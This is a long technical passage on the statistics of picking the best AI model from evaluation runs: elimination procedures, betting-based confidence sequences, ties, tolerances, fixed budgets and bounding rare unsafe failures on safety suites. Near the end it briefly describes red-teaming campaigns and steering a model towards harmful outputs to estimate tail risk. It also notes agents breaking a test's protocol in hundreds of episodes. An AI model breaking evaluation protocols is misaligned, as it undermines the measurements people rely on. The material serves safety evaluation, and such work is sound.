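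The constant factors reverse this ranking. Median Elimination has to divide its tolerance and error probability among many rounds, with a quarter of the tolerance and half of the error probability going to the first. With a tolerance just under 5 points, that round alone takes about 122,600 runs of each model, or 613,000 runs for five models, while equal sampling needs only 18,425 runs in total to complete the whole task.

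Hassidim, Kupfer and Singer (2020), in *An Optimal Elimination Algorithm for Learning a Best Arm*, calculated that equal sampling needs fewer runs than Median Elimination whenever there are fewer than 2^1500 arms, a number with 452 digits. For 100 arms, they calculated that Median Elimination needs more than 1,000 times (K/ε²) ln(1/δ) runs. At a 5 percent error probability, equal sampling needs about 5 times (K/ε²) ln(1/δ) runs for 100 arms and 11 times for a million, because ln K grows slowly. They also tested both procedures on 300,000 simulated arms with a tolerance of 20 points. Median Elimination used 9.26 billion samples and equal sampling used 234 million, and both found the best arm in all 1,000 trials.

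Hassidim and colleagues' own algorithm has a much smaller constant. For δ up to 5 percent, it needs at most 18 (K/ε²) ln(1/δ) samples. A variant for small δ and very many arms approaches ½ (K/ε²) ln(1/δ), the least that any elimination procedure can achieve in the limit. A team with five models gains nothing from their algorithm, though, because it switches to equal sampling below 100,000 arms.

Convenient proofs can also inflate constants. Even-Dar and colleagues describe another elimination procedure, for a team that knows all the mean scores but not which model has which. It runs each rival (8/Δ²) ln(2K/δ) times before dropping it. For five models with tied rivals, that is about 84,800 runs, nearly ten times as many as the fixed sample, even though the fixed sample uses less information. Even-Dar and colleagues wanted the right dependence on the gaps and had no reason to reduce the 8.

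### Betting on the better model

Khosravi and Huo build their confidence sequences from bets, which greatly reduces the number of extra evaluation runs needed to allow continual checking. All the models answer the same tasks. For each pair, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and, before every task, bets a fixed fraction λ of the current capital that the first model will outscore the second. With 0-or-1 scores, the capital is multiplied by 1 + λ when only the first model succeeds and by 1 − λ when only the second does. If the first model is no better than the second, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however many tasks are run. Large capital is therefore evidence that the first model is better, and the team can check it after every task.

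The best stake depends on the gap between the models, which the team doesn't know. Khosravi and Huo therefore divide the money among five gamblers, who stake 3, 6, 12, 25 and 50 percent of their capital. If the true gap is 5 points and the models' scores are independent, the best stake is about 10 percent, so the 12 percent gambler does nearly as well. Compared with giving all the money to the best of the five, dividing it reduces the final capital by at most a factor of five, which lowers the evidence by only 1.6 on a natural log scale.

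Their method ranks all the models, but the team can use the same bets to find only the best one. The team drops a model once the capital of a bet on another model against it reaches 4/δ, or 80. The chance that any of the four bets against A reaches 80, which would eliminate A, is at most 5 percent. In the example, A takes about 2,300 tasks on average to beat any one rival, and somewhat longer to beat the last of the four. The total is roughly 12,500 runs, an eighth of the figure for successive elimination with the simple radius, and the team still doesn't need to know the gap.

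The five stakes limit what the method can detect. When both models score near 50 percent and their scores are independent, even the 3 percent gambler loses money over time if the gap is below about 0.75 points, so the evidence never accumulates. A team that wants to detect smaller gaps has to add smaller stakes before it begins.

In the six-model simulation with 200 looks, Khosravi and Huo's method produced a false statement in 1.6 percent of cases. They also replayed results for 395 language models from a public leaderboard, and stopped testing each model once there was enough data to decide whether it belonged in the top three. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, this took 6.2 percent of the full evaluation. The share was low partly because most of the 395 models were far from third place. For the top twenty alone, it was 31 percent. The guarantee holds only if the team fixes the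 set of models in advance and presents the tasks in random order.

### Predictions and selective labelling

Other recent methods reduce the noise in the scores or the cost of labelling them. Tolochinsky and colleagues use earlier models' results to predict how each candidate would score on tasks it hasn't yet run, then use every actual run to correct the bias in those predictions. If predicted and true scores have correlation ρ, the variance can fall to 1 − ρ² times its original value, so a correlation of 0.7 roughly halves it. To pick the best model 95 percent of the time, their method, PULSE, needed up to 46 percent fewer runs than UCB-E, a standard fixed-budget procedure that always runs the model with the highest upper confidence limit. The researchers could measure that 95 percent because they already knew which model was best. A team testing new models doesn't know this, so it can't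 tell from its own results whether its budget has reached the same level.

Human grading may cost more than running the models. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2025) introduces Select-LLM, a method for choosing which queries to send to annotators, starting with those on which the candidates agree least. On 23 datasets, it found the best model with 14.9 to 81.8 percent fewer labels than the strongest competing method. As with PULSE, the savings were measured against known answers, so they don't provide a rule for when to stop.

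The table compares the procedures on the five-model example, with all rivals 5 points behind and a 5 percent error probability.

| Procedure | Must know the gap? | Typical runs in all | Multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | No | 4,770 | 1 |
| Equal fixed sample (Hoeffding) | Yes | 8,765 | 1.8 |
| Elimination by betting, five stakes | No | about 12,500 | 2.6 |
| Elimination with at most 100 planned looks | No, but may end undecided | 18,000 | 3.8 |
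| Track-and-Stop, proved threshold | No | 27,500 | 5.8 |
| Equal rotation with Track-and-Stop's stopping rule | No | 30,800 | 6.5 |
| LUCB with the simple radius | No | 92,000 | 19 |
| Successive elimination with the simple radius | No | 103,500 | 22 |
| LUCB1 as published | No | 182,000 | 38 |
| Median Elimination, first round only | Needs a tolerance below the gap | 613,000 | 128 |

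## Unknown gaps, ties and budgets that run out

Of the procedures compared above, the equal fixed sample used the fewest runs, but its guarantee holds only if the team is right about the gap. The adaptive procedures keep the error probability at or below 5 percent even when the gap is unknown, so best-arm identification is still useful in that case. But without knowing the gap, a team using them can't say beforehand how many runs the test will take.

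The number of runs needed depends heavily on the gap between the best model and its rivals, which the team doesn't know at the start. With four tied rivals near 50 percent, Track-and-Stop with its proved threshold typically takes 27,500 runs in total if they trail the best model by 5 points, 194,000 if they trail by 2, and 842,000 if they trail by 1. The chance of a wrong pick is at most 5 percent in every case.

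### A plan for 5 points when the gap is 2

Suppose a team plans for a 5-point gap, runs each model 1,750 times and picks the one with the highest average. If the gap is really 2 points, the difference between A's average and a rival's has a standard deviation of 1.7 points. A given rival then beats A by luck about 12 percent of the time. With four rivals, at least one beats A in about 30 percent of tests, which is six times the risk the team meant to accept. With the same design, the team would need 10,955 runs per model to bring the risk back to 5 percent.

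A small pilot can't measure the gap reliably. After 200 runs of each model, the difference between two averages has a standard deviation of 5 points, which is too large to tell a 5-point gap from a 2-point one. The pilot also tends to overstate the leader's advantage, because the leader is ahead partly by luck. If five models were identical, the first would still beat the second by about 2.4 points on average after 200 runs each. Cutting the standard deviation to 1 point takes 5,000 runs per model, nearly three times the size of the test the pilot was meant to plan.

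If a team expected a lead of 5 points and sees only 1.5 in the main test, it has reason to doubt its plan. But if it then adds runs until the lead looks clear, it is checking repeatedly with a rule designed for a single check, and the 5 percent error rate no longer holds.

### What it costs not to know

In principle, adapting to an unknown gap increases the number of runs only by the log log(1/Δ) factor mentioned earlier. Chen and Li (2015), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity for Best Arm Identification*, trace this factor to Farrell's 1964 result for the simplest case, deciding whether one arm's mean is above or below a known value.

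The extra factor comes from the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far a running average strays by chance. After t runs of pure noise, the average is usually within two standard deviations of its true value. But over an endless series of runs, it repeatedly strays to about √(2 ln ln t) standard deviations, which grows without limit. A procedure that stops at any fixed number of standard deviations will therefore eventually stop because of noise alone, so its threshold has to rise with t. It can rise very slowly, because √(2 ln ln t) is 1.97 at a thousand runs and 2.29 at a million.

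Farrell's result doesn't establish how often a procedure must be this slow. Chen and Li show that any δ-correct procedure is slow at some gap in almost every interval between one value and 2.7 times that value. A designer can still make the procedure fast at chosen gaps.

With several rivals, the procedure also has to discover how their gaps are spread. Chen and Li conjectured a formula for this cost, and two groups proved it independently in September 2026: Aronow, Kallus and Lopatto (2026), in *A Positive Resolution of the Gap-Entropy Conjecture*, and Yao, Zhao and Zhou (2026), in *Gap Entropy and Almost Instance-Wise Optimal Best-Arm Identification*, who also checked their main theorems by computer. Let H be the sum of 1/Δ² over the rivals. Up to constant factors, a single procedure can find the best model on every set of means in

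H × (ln(1/δ) + Ent) + (1/Δ²) × ln ln(1/Δ)

runs, where Δ in the last term is the smallest gap. To calculate the gap entropy, Ent, sort the rivals into groups whose gaps are within a factor of two of each other, find each group's share p of H, and add up p ln(1/p). Aronow and colleagues explain the entropy by dividing the allowed error among the groups. The cheapest division gives each group a part of δ in proportion to its share of H, and the total cost then contains exactly this term.

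For the original running example, with gaps of 5, 10, 15 and 20 points, the entropy is about 0.8, compared with 3.0 for ln(1/δ). With four rivals, it cannot exceed ln 4, or about 1.4. In theory, then, not knowing the gaps adds relatively few runs when comparing a handful of models. The proved thresholds that teams can use today require more extra runs than this, as Track-and-Stop's did to allow for continual checking.

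### Why a tie never ends

All of this assumes that one model is strictly best. If A and B tie for the highest mean, a δ-correct procedure with δ at 5 percent runs forever at least 90 percent of the time. Raising B's mean very slightly would make A the wrong answer but would hardly change the distribution of the first million scores. The procedure would therefore name A within those runs with almost the same probability as in the tie, so that probability can be at most δ. The same argument works for any number of runs and, by symmetry, for naming B, so the procedure stops with probability at most 2δ.

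Allowing the answer "A and B are tied" doesn't help. In *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, a study of how AI agents recover from failures, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove that a procedure with an error rate of at most δ can certify an exact tie with probability at most δ, even with unlimited runs. The proof is the same. If the procedure announced a tie more often than that, it would also do so when the means differed by an amount too small to detect, and the announcement would then be false.

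Exact ties are probably rare unless two candidates are the same model under different names, but a near tie is almost as bad. Two models near 50 percent that differ by a tenth of a point need at least 5.3 million runs. (Ties further down are harmless, since nobody needs to know whether D beats E.)

### Setting a tolerance

A tolerance ε limits the number of runs needed, even when the top models are tied. With LUCB's stopping rule, equal rotation and the simple confidence sequence from the previous section, an evaluation with a tie at the top stops after about 20,700 runs per model when ε is 5 points. The tolerance also saves runs when there is a gap Δ between the top two models, because the evaluation can stop once the leader's lower margin of error and the runner-up's upper margin add up to less than ε + Δ. With ε and Δ both at 5 points, it stops after about 4,570 runs per model, compared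 with 20,700 for an exact answer.

A fixed sample also works. Replacing the gap with ε in the earlier formula gives 1,753 runs per model for a tolerance of 5 points, the same number as for an assumed 5-point gap. Without assuming a gap, the team can promise only that its chosen model is within 5 points of the best.

A wrong pick inside the tolerance no longer counts as an error. When four rivals trail by 2 points, the test still picks one of them about 30 percent of the time. The remaining 5 percent chance of error applies to models barely outside the tolerance. In this design, the chance of picking a model 10 points below the best is less than one in ten million.

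How large ε should be depends on how much harm picking a worse model would do. *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Audibert, Bubeck and Munos, 2010) measures the loss by the expected shortfall, which is the sum over all rivals of each one's gap times the probability of picking it. A 12 percent chance of picking a model that is 2 points worse gives an expected shortfall of 0.24 points. With two models and 1,750 runs of each, the expected shortfall stays below 0.3 points whatever the gap is, because mistakes are frequent only when the gap is small.

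To turn points into harm, suppose the chosen model will handle a million tasks before the team replaces it, each extra failure costs $1, and each test run costs 50 cents. A shortfall of one point then costs $10,000. The team can add the largest loss the tolerance permits to the price of the test:

- ε = 5 points: $50,000 + $4,400 = $54,400
- ε = 2.8 points: $28,000 + $14,000 = $42,000
- ε = 1 point: $10,000 + $109,600 = $119,600

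The total cost is lowest when ε is about 2.8 points. The best ε is proportional to the cube root of the price of a run divided by the cost of a failure, so if the price of a run stays fixed, failures must become eight times as expensive before the best ε halves. This calculation treats all failures as equally harmful. If a few failures cause most of the harm, the average score is the wrong quantity to set a tolerance on.

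### One winner or a list

A team may prefer a list of every model within ε of the best, so that it can choose among them by price or speed. In *Finding All ε-Good Arms in Stochastic Bandits*, Mason, Jain and colleagues (2020) argue that a cut-off relative to the best is safer than a list of fixed length. In their example of a weekly caption contest, 27 entries came within 20 percent of the top rating one week and 748 did in another.

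Listing every model within ε of the best can take far more runs than finding a single winner. The procedure has to locate the cut-off, which lies ε below the best mean, and place every model on the correct side of it. In the running example with ε at 6 points, the cut-off is 0.64 and the correct list is A and B. B is only 1 point above the cut-off, so the procedure needs enough runs of B to resolve that margin. It also needs enough runs of A to rule out a mean above 0.71, which would put the cut-off above B's mean. With normal scores of variance 1/4, the lower bound that Mason and colleagues proved is about 22,000 runs, whereas the minimum for finding A alone is 2,370.

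The number of runs needed depends on where the cut-off falls. A tolerance of 7.5 points puts it midway between B and C, and the bound drops to about 5,300. A tolerance of exactly 5 points puts it on B itself, and the procedure never finishes, for the same reason it never finishes on a tie. Mason and colleagues solve this by adding a slack, γ. The list must include every model within ε of the best and none more than ε + γ below it. No interval then has to be much narrower than γ, so each model needs at most on the order of 1/γ² runs, apart from a logarithmic factor. Their procedure runs three models in each round: the one with the highest upper limit, to locate the cut-off, and one on either side of the cut-off whose interval still crosses it.

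### How often a test reaches a verdict

Xu and colleagues measured how often a test of this kind can identify a winner. They took AI agents that had failed partway through a task, froze the state at that point, and tried several recovery actions from it many times. The arms here are the recovery actions: retry the step, verify the current result, or replace the agent.

Evaluators often judge such tests by "set agreement", which is how often two independent batches of runs pick the same best action or the same set of tied actions. Xu and colleagues tested three GPT-5.6 models on 12 failed checkpoints, running each of three actions eight times, for a total of 864 episodes. With one run per action in each batch, the model called Luna had 85.4 percent agreement, yet the selected actions succeeded in only 1.4 percent of fresh runs. Whenever the two batches agreed, all three actions had scored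 zero in both. Choosing models and actions by agreement gave 1.3 percent success, compared with 6.5 percent when choosing by average score. Success was so low partly because 487 episodes ended when the model broke the test's protocol, and only 364 reached the scoring program.

The researchers also prove that this can happen beyond their own data. Two actions that succeed 90 and 80 percent of the time produce any given sequence of winners and ties with the same probability as two that succeed 20 and 10 percent of the time, so a record of winners alone can't distinguish a pair of good actions from a pair of bad ones.

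In planning tasks, where the agents did much better, agreement was misleading in the other direction. For the model Terra, in the second of two sets of tasks, agreement fell from 40.4 to 8.3 percent as the batches grew from one run per action to four, while success stayed near 76 percent. The larger batches broke ties that had arisen by chance, which lowered agreement without changing quality.

As a sounder rule, Xu and colleagues use a certificate based on Hoeffding's inequality. With m actions and n runs of each, let

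ρ = √(ln(2m/δ)/(2n)).

The rule certifies an action if its average exceeds every other action's average by more than 2ρ, and otherwise abstains. The probability of a false certification is at most δ. The rule was tested on simulated scores for three actions, with δ set to 5 percent and 360,000 comparisons for each combination of gap and sample size.

| Runs per action | Lead required (points) | Certified, 40-point gap | Certified, 6-point gap |
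|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 38.7 | 40.5% | less than 0.001% |
| 128 | 27.4 | 97.9% | 0% |
| 256 | 19.3 | 100% | 0.002% |
| 512 | 13.7 | 100% | 0.04% |

At 512 runs per action, the rule certified the better action in only 136 of the 360,000 comparisons with a 6-point gap, because the required lead was still more than twice the true one. The researchers' formula guarantees a certificate with probability 1 − δ after 8 ln(2m/δ)/Δ² runs per action, which is about 240 runs for the 40-point gap and 10,600 for the 6-point gap. There were no false certificates at any gap or sample size, although the permitted error rate was 5 percent. The rule is therefore very cautious, and a sharper test would certify somewhat sooner.

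The scores were simulated, so this experiment tests the statistical rule and not the agents. A small pilot with real agents had a similar outcome. With 12 checkpoints and 32 runs per action, only one checkpoint yielded a certificate, and none did after the researchers corrected for testing 12 at once. They estimated that recovery actions typically differ by 5 to 10 points. The certificate is also valid only for a sample size fixed in advance, so a team that checks the results as runs come in needs a confidence sequence.

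### When the runs run out

Most teams have a limit on runs, and an adaptive procedure may reach it before its stopping rule is satisfied. *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* (Balagopalan, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls a procedure δ-correct if the probability that it stops by itself and names the wrong model is at most δ. A procedure cut off by the run limit has not stopped by itself, so the team has to answer "undecided" to keep the guarantee.

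If the budget runs out before the test stops, the test's confidence level does not apply to whichever model is ahead. Suppose one model is 2 points better than each of four others, and a team with a limit of 8,750 runs rotates through all five using the Track-and-Stop stopping rule. The test will almost never stop in time, and the leader at the limit will be the wrong model about 30 percent of the time. Saying the team chose that leader "with 95 percent confidence" would be false, even though the team used a valid procedure.

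If a team that ends undecided used a confidence sequence, it can still list the models not yet excluded, and the best model is on that list with probability at least 95 percent. It can also report the tolerance it has reached, which is the highest upper limit among the rivals minus the leader's lower limit. After 1,750 runs per model with the simple radius, a leader 2 points ahead is within 13.5 points of the best model, with the same 95 percent confidence. With a single planned look and the narrower radius ρ, the figure is 5.8 points.

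### Procedures for a fixed budget

Audibert and colleagues introduced two procedures for a team that must name a model when its runs are used up. One of them, Successive Rejects, divides the budget into K − 1 phases, where K is the number of models. In each phase it runs every remaining model equally often, then drops the one with the lowest average. With five models and 8,765 runs in total, the first model dropped gets 983 runs, the second 1,229, the third 1,638, and the two finalists 2,457 each. Equal sampling would give every model 1,753.

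Audibert and colleagues proved that, with n runs in all, its error probability is at most

(K(K − 1)/2) × exp(−(n − K)/(c × H₂)).

The constant c is 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K, or 1.78 for five models. H₂ is the largest value of a model's rank divided by its squared gap, where models are ranked from best to worst and only those from the second down are counted.

Their other procedure is UCB-E, the benchmark for PULSE in the previous section. Its upper confidence limit for a model is the average plus √(a/s), where s is the number of runs that model has had. The second term favours models with few runs, and a controls how strongly. The best proven setting is a = (25/36)(n − K)/H₁, where H₁ is the sum of inverse squared gaps that appears in LUCB1's bound. If a is too small, the best model may never get enough runs to recover from a bad start, and if a is too large, UCB-E approaches equal sampling.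 H₁ can be estimated during the test, but Audibert and colleagues could not prove that this works and doubted that it does in general.

The table shows both quantities for the same 8,765 runs under four sets of gaps.

| Gaps of the four rivals (points) | Error bound for Successive Rejects | Best proven a for UCB-E |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0.05% | 12.2 |
| 5, 10, 15, 20 | 2.2% | 6.3 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 86% | 3.0 |
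| 2, 2, 2, 2 | over 100%, so no information | 0.5 |

Successive Rejects needs no tuning, so a team can run it without knowing the gaps, but the team then can't tell which row of the table applies. Putting the observed gaps into the formula doesn't give a valid bound, because if the test picks the wrong model, the team measures the gaps from that model, and they may look large by chance. A team must know the gaps to run UCB-E as the theorem prescribes. UCB-E's published bound is also very loose. In the running example, with the correct a, the bound doesn't fall to 5 percent until about 313,000 runs.

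### The price of a fixed budget

Carpentier and Locatelli (2016), in *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem*, proved that not knowing the gaps has an unavoidable cost here. If a team knows a good upper limit on H, a procedure can make its error probability fall like exp(−T/H), up to constants in the exponent, where T is the budget. Without that knowledge, every procedure has at least one problem on which the error probability is no smaller than

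(1/6) × exp(−400T/(H ln K)),

provided that T and H are large enough. To reach the same small error probability on that problem, the budget has to be larger by a factor of order ln K, which is 1.6 for five models and 4.6 for a hundred.

Under fixed confidence this factor disappears as δ shrinks, because a procedure can keep running when the problem is hard. Under a fixed budget, runs used to learn the gaps can't be used to compare the leaders. *Minimax Optimal Algorithms for Fixed-Budget Best Arm Identification* (Komiyama, Tsuchiya and Honda, 2022) explains that learning the gaps has to take up a fixed share of the whole budget, because an estimate from only the first √T runs is wrong far more often than the final answer should be.

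The theorem shows how budgets must grow, but it doesn't give a usable error rate. With the running example's H and 8,765 runs, the expression is smaller than 10⁻¹⁶⁰⁰. Komiyama and colleagues call the constant of 400 far too loose. The extra runs also aren't needed on every problem. *On Best-Arm Identification with a Fixed Budget in Non-Parametric Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) points out that the proof guarantees they are needed for one problem out of a collection of K.

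Qin had asked whether fixed budgets have a single measure of difficulty that one procedure can match on every problem, as T\* is for fixed confidence. In July 2026, *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification* (Goldberger, 2026) proved that no such measure exists for three or more models. The benchmark is a team that knows the models' mean scores in advance and divides its runs in the best fixed proportions. With five models and normally distributed scores, any procedure without that knowledge needs at least about 1.4 times as many runs on some problems to reach the same very small error probability.

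A team that has a fixed budget of runs and must state its risk in advance can still use equal sampling with a tolerance. With 8,765 runs, it can promise with 95 percent confidence that the model it picks is within 5 points of the best. Successive Rejects will often do better when the rivals are spread out, because it gives the finalists 40 percent more runs, but the team can't say how much better without knowing the gaps.

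## Rare failures and the search for the safest model

A tolerance of 5 points is reasonable for models that succeed on about half their tasks. It can't help a team choose the safest of several models that all fail less than 1 percent of the time, because their failure rates are all within 1 point of each other. Here each run scores 1 if it produces the unsafe behaviour the team is looking for and 0 otherwise, and the best model has the lowest failure rate. Under the one-over-gap-squared rule, such small gaps require a very large number of runs. If two models fail 0.1 and 0.2 percent of the time, the gap Δ is 0.001, and 2.65 × 2/Δ² comes to 5.3 million runs.

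That figure is about 170 times too high. The rule uses a variance of 0.25, but a model that fails once in 1,000 runs has a variance of about 0.001, and its rival's is about 0.002. Using their average, 0.0015, in the formula T\* = 8σ²/Δ² lowers the minimum to about 32,000 runs.

### Counting failures instead of runs

The KL bound takes the low variance into account more exactly. When x and y are both small, the second term of kl(x, y) is close to y − x, which leaves

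kl(x, y) ≈ x ln(x/y) + y − x.

This is the divergence between two Poisson distributions, which describe how many rare, independent events occur in a large number of trials. In the hardest alternative world, both models have the same failure rate, m, between 0.1 and 0.2 percent. Under the ideal split, a run of either model gives the same evidence against that world, so kl(0.001, m) = kl(0.002, m). Solving this gives m = 0.001 × 4/e, or 0.147 percent, and the evidence per run is 0.001 × (4/e − ln 4) = 0.0000852. T\* is the reciprocal of this, about 11,730, and multiplying by 2.65 gives a minimum of about 31,100 runs.

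Every term in the approximation is proportional to the failure rates. If both rates are a hundred times smaller, each run gives a hundredth of the evidence, and the minimum rises to 3.1 million runs. The number of runs therefore grows as 1/p for a fixed ratio between the rates, where p is the safer model's failure rate. Under the worst-case rule, it would grow as 1/p², and the comparison would require 53 billion runs.

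The number of failures the team has to see depends on the ratio between the two models' failure rates, as the table of minimum runs for two models shows. At the minimum, the team sees about 16 failures from the safer model and 29 from the other, whether the rates are one in a thousand or one in a million. When the rates are lower, it takes more runs to see that many failures.

| Failure rate of the safer model | Rival fails 10 times as often | Rival fails twice as often | Rival fails 1.2 times as often |
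|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,200 | 31,100 | 582,000 |
| 0.01% | 12,100 | 311,000 | 5.8 million |
| 0.001% | 121,000 | 3.1 million | 58 million |

If the safest of five models fails 0.1 percent of the time and the other four fail 0.2 percent of the time, identifying the safest takes at least about 67,000 runs.

Working procedures need more runs than this, and the choice of procedure matters far more for rare failures than for rates near 50 percent. Successive elimination with the simple radius would typically take 166 million runs to separate a failure rate of 0.1 percent from one of 0.2 percent, because it relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for the worst possible variance. The Track-and-Stop stopping rule uses KL divergences and takes about 186,000 runs. Khosravi and Huo's betting method takes about 58,000, because the gambler's capital changes only on tasks where exactly one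 of the two models fails. The method needs about 87 such tasks, and finding them means running both models on about 29,000 tasks.

*Best Arm Identification in Rare Events* (Bhattacharjee, Vijayan and Juneja, 2023) derived the Poisson approximation for online advertising, where perhaps one viewer in a thousand clicks and few of those buy. Recalculating the ideal shares throughout the test, as Track-and-Stop does, takes a lot of computing when nearly every result is zero. With the approximation, the paper's algorithm ran 6 to 12 times faster and needed 1 to 13 percent more samples. This suits advertisers, who can show an advertisement for almost nothing. An AI evaluator usually pays much more for a run than for the calculation, so the exact version, which needs fewer runs, is the better choice.

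Bhattacharjee and colleagues' model also allows rewards of different sizes, so it can handle failures of different severity. Suppose one AI model fails once in 1,000 runs, at $100 per failure, and another fails once in 100,000 runs, at $15,000 per failure. The expected harm is 10 cents per run for the first and 15 cents for the second. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that the evidence per run is at most of the same order as the rarer event's probability. Comparing these two models therefore takes at least about 3.7 million runs, even though the first one fails fairly often. The team also has to state an upper limit on the cost of a single failure. Advertisers can do this because they know their highest price, but for some kinds of harm nobody can name such a limit with confidence.

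### When every model comes back clean

Suppose five models have failure rates of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05 percent, and a team runs each one 500 times. The expected number of failures across all 2,500 runs is 0.75, so the team has a 47 percent chance of seeing none. In that case, all five models have identical records, even though the worst fails five times as often as the best.

If two models, A and B, each complete n runs without a failure, no statistical method can rank them from that result. Two clean records are equally likely whether A fails at rate p and B at half that rate, or the rates are swapped. The likelihood ratio between these two cases is therefore exactly 1, however large n is.

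The clean runs do limit how high each failure rate can be. A model with failure rate p gets through n independent runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The team can rule out, at 95 percent confidence, every rate for which this is below 0.05. The highest rate it can't rule out is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 in statisticians' "rule of three" is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded up. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a model's failure rate is below 1 percent takes ln 0.05/ln 0.99 runs without a failure, which rounds up to 299. Showing that it is below 0.1 percent takes 2,995.

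These numbers apply to one model. If the team wants the bounds for all five models to hold together with 95 percent confidence, it has to allow each a 1 percent chance of error, which raises the numbers to 459 and 4,603 clean runs per model. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for a proportion. Half the allowed error goes to the lower limit even when there are no failures, so the upper limit is about 3.7 divided by the number of runs, instead of the 3 in the rule of three.

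Ranking models by these upper bounds would be a mistake. A model with 3,000 runs without a failure has a bound of 0.1 percent and a model with 300 has a bound of 1 percent, but the difference reflects only how many times the team ran each one. An adaptive procedure that ran some models more often than others would produce this kind of misleading order.

The bounds are still useful to a team that will accept any model whose failure rate is within some tolerance ε of the best. Since no failure rate can be below zero, a model whose rate is at most ε always qualifies. With a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points, a team that gets 4,603 clean runs from each of five models can pick any of them. If it chose one model in advance and got 2,995 clean runs from it, it would have the same guarantee without running the other four. The guarantee is only that the chosen model's failure rate is at most 0.1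 percent, and the team still doesn't know which model is safest.

To identify the safest model, a procedure has to record failures. Even if one model never fails and the only other model fails 0.1 percent of the time, a reliable procedure needs at least 7,200 runs on average, during which the second model fails between two and three times.

### An audit of eight safety suites

Kaur used these formulas to check how informative a clean result is on eight widely used safety suites. For five of them, the table shows the probability that a model completes the suite without a failure at each of three true failure rates.

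| Suite | Prompts | Clean at 1% | Clean at 0.1% | Clean at 0.01% | Upper bound after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 8.1% | 77.9% | 97.5% | 1.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 4.3% | 73.1% | 96.9% | 0.95% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 1.8% | 67.0% | 96.1% | 0.75% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.5% | 59.4% | 94.9% | 0.57% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | below 0.001% | 12.2% | 81.1% | 0.14% |

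All the figures come from (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that a model with failure rate p gets through n prompts without failing. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts has a 73.1 percent chance of a clean result on StrongREJECT's 313 prompts, and a 59.4 percent chance on a set of 520. SafetyBench, the largest of the eight, is still too small to keep that chance below 5 percent.

The audit compares only sample sizes. Kaur took the failure rates as given, and the suites don't all measure the same thing. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless requests that a model should not refuse, while SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. The calculation also treats prompts as independent, although the prompts in many suites come from a few templates.

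Kaur disputes critics' conclusion that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. A few hundred prompts should reveal a harm that occurs in 1 percent of responses. Seven of the eight suites have at least 299 prompts, so zero failures on any one of those seven puts the failure rate below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence.

To measure how strong such evidence is, Kaur compares two hypotheses: that the model fails at an elevated rate p, or at half that rate. After n clean prompts, the likelihood ratio is

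Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

A team multiplies its odds that the model has the elevated rate by Λ, so a small Λ is strong evidence for the lower rate. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, Λ is 0.07 when p is 1 percent, which cuts the odds by a factor of nearly 14. When p is 0.1 percent, Λ is 0.77 and the odds hardly change.

The team decides how small Λ must be from the costs of its two possible mistakes. If L is the cost of deploying an unsafe model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay, and O is the prior odds that the model is unsafe, deployment is worthwhile once Λ falls to

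τ = 1/(L × O).

If the odds are even and an unsafe deployment is a hundred times as bad as a delay, τ is 0.01. Reaching it takes 915 clean prompts for a 1 percent harm, 9,204 for 0.1 percent and 92,097 for 0.01 percent. Kaur treats 100,000 prompts as the feasible maximum. For harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000, even that many clean prompts can't halve the odds. Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence for these harms instead of a larger benchmark.

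The case for common harms is convincing for bounding one model's failure rate, but comparing two models takes far more prompts. Kaur calculates that a team needs 3,679 prompts per model to detect the difference between failure rates of 1 percent and 0.5 percent with 80 percent probability, at a 5 percent false-alarm rate. That is twelve times the 299 needed to bound a single model's rate at 1 percent, and none of the eight suites has close to that many prompts. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the model that fails 1 percent of the time has fewer failures than the one that fails 0.5 percent of the time in about 13 percent of tests, and the two tie in another 10 percent.

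### Making failures more common

If a team needs a few dozen failures and ordinary runs rarely produce one, it can look for tests that produce them more often. Kaur's formula applies to these too, with p and p/2 replaced by the test's success rates against an unsafe and a safe model. A red-teaming campaign, in which an expert adapts each attack to the last response, might break an unsafe model 90 percent of the time and a safe one 10 percent of the time. One failed campaign then provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts at a rate of 0.1 percent. If the campaign breaks safe models 90 percent of the time as well, its result tells the team nothing. (These rates are illustrations, and a whole campaign counts as one run, however many prompts the expert sends.)

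A test of this kind can also rank models with few campaigns. With success rates of 90 and 10 percent, the minimum is about seven campaigns in total. But the test ranks models by their resistance to that expert, and the most resistant model may not be the one that fails least often in ordinary use.

Importance sampling makes failures more common and then corrects the estimate for the increase. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations that pushes it towards harmful answers. They sample answers from the unsafe version and weight each harmful one by how likely the original model was to produce it, relative to the unsafe version. If an answer is 50 times as likely from the unsafe version, it counts as one-fiftieth of a failure. The average of the weighted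 scores is an unbiased estimate of the original model's failure rate on that prompt.

The researchers tested five open-weight models on 313 harmful requests. Their estimates generally agreed with those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. If that saving applied equally to two models with failure rates of 0.01 and 0.02 percent, the minimum number of runs needed to rank them would fall from 311,000 to between 16,000 and 31,000. However, the comparison excluded requests that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 ordinary samples, so it doesn't cover the rarest failures.

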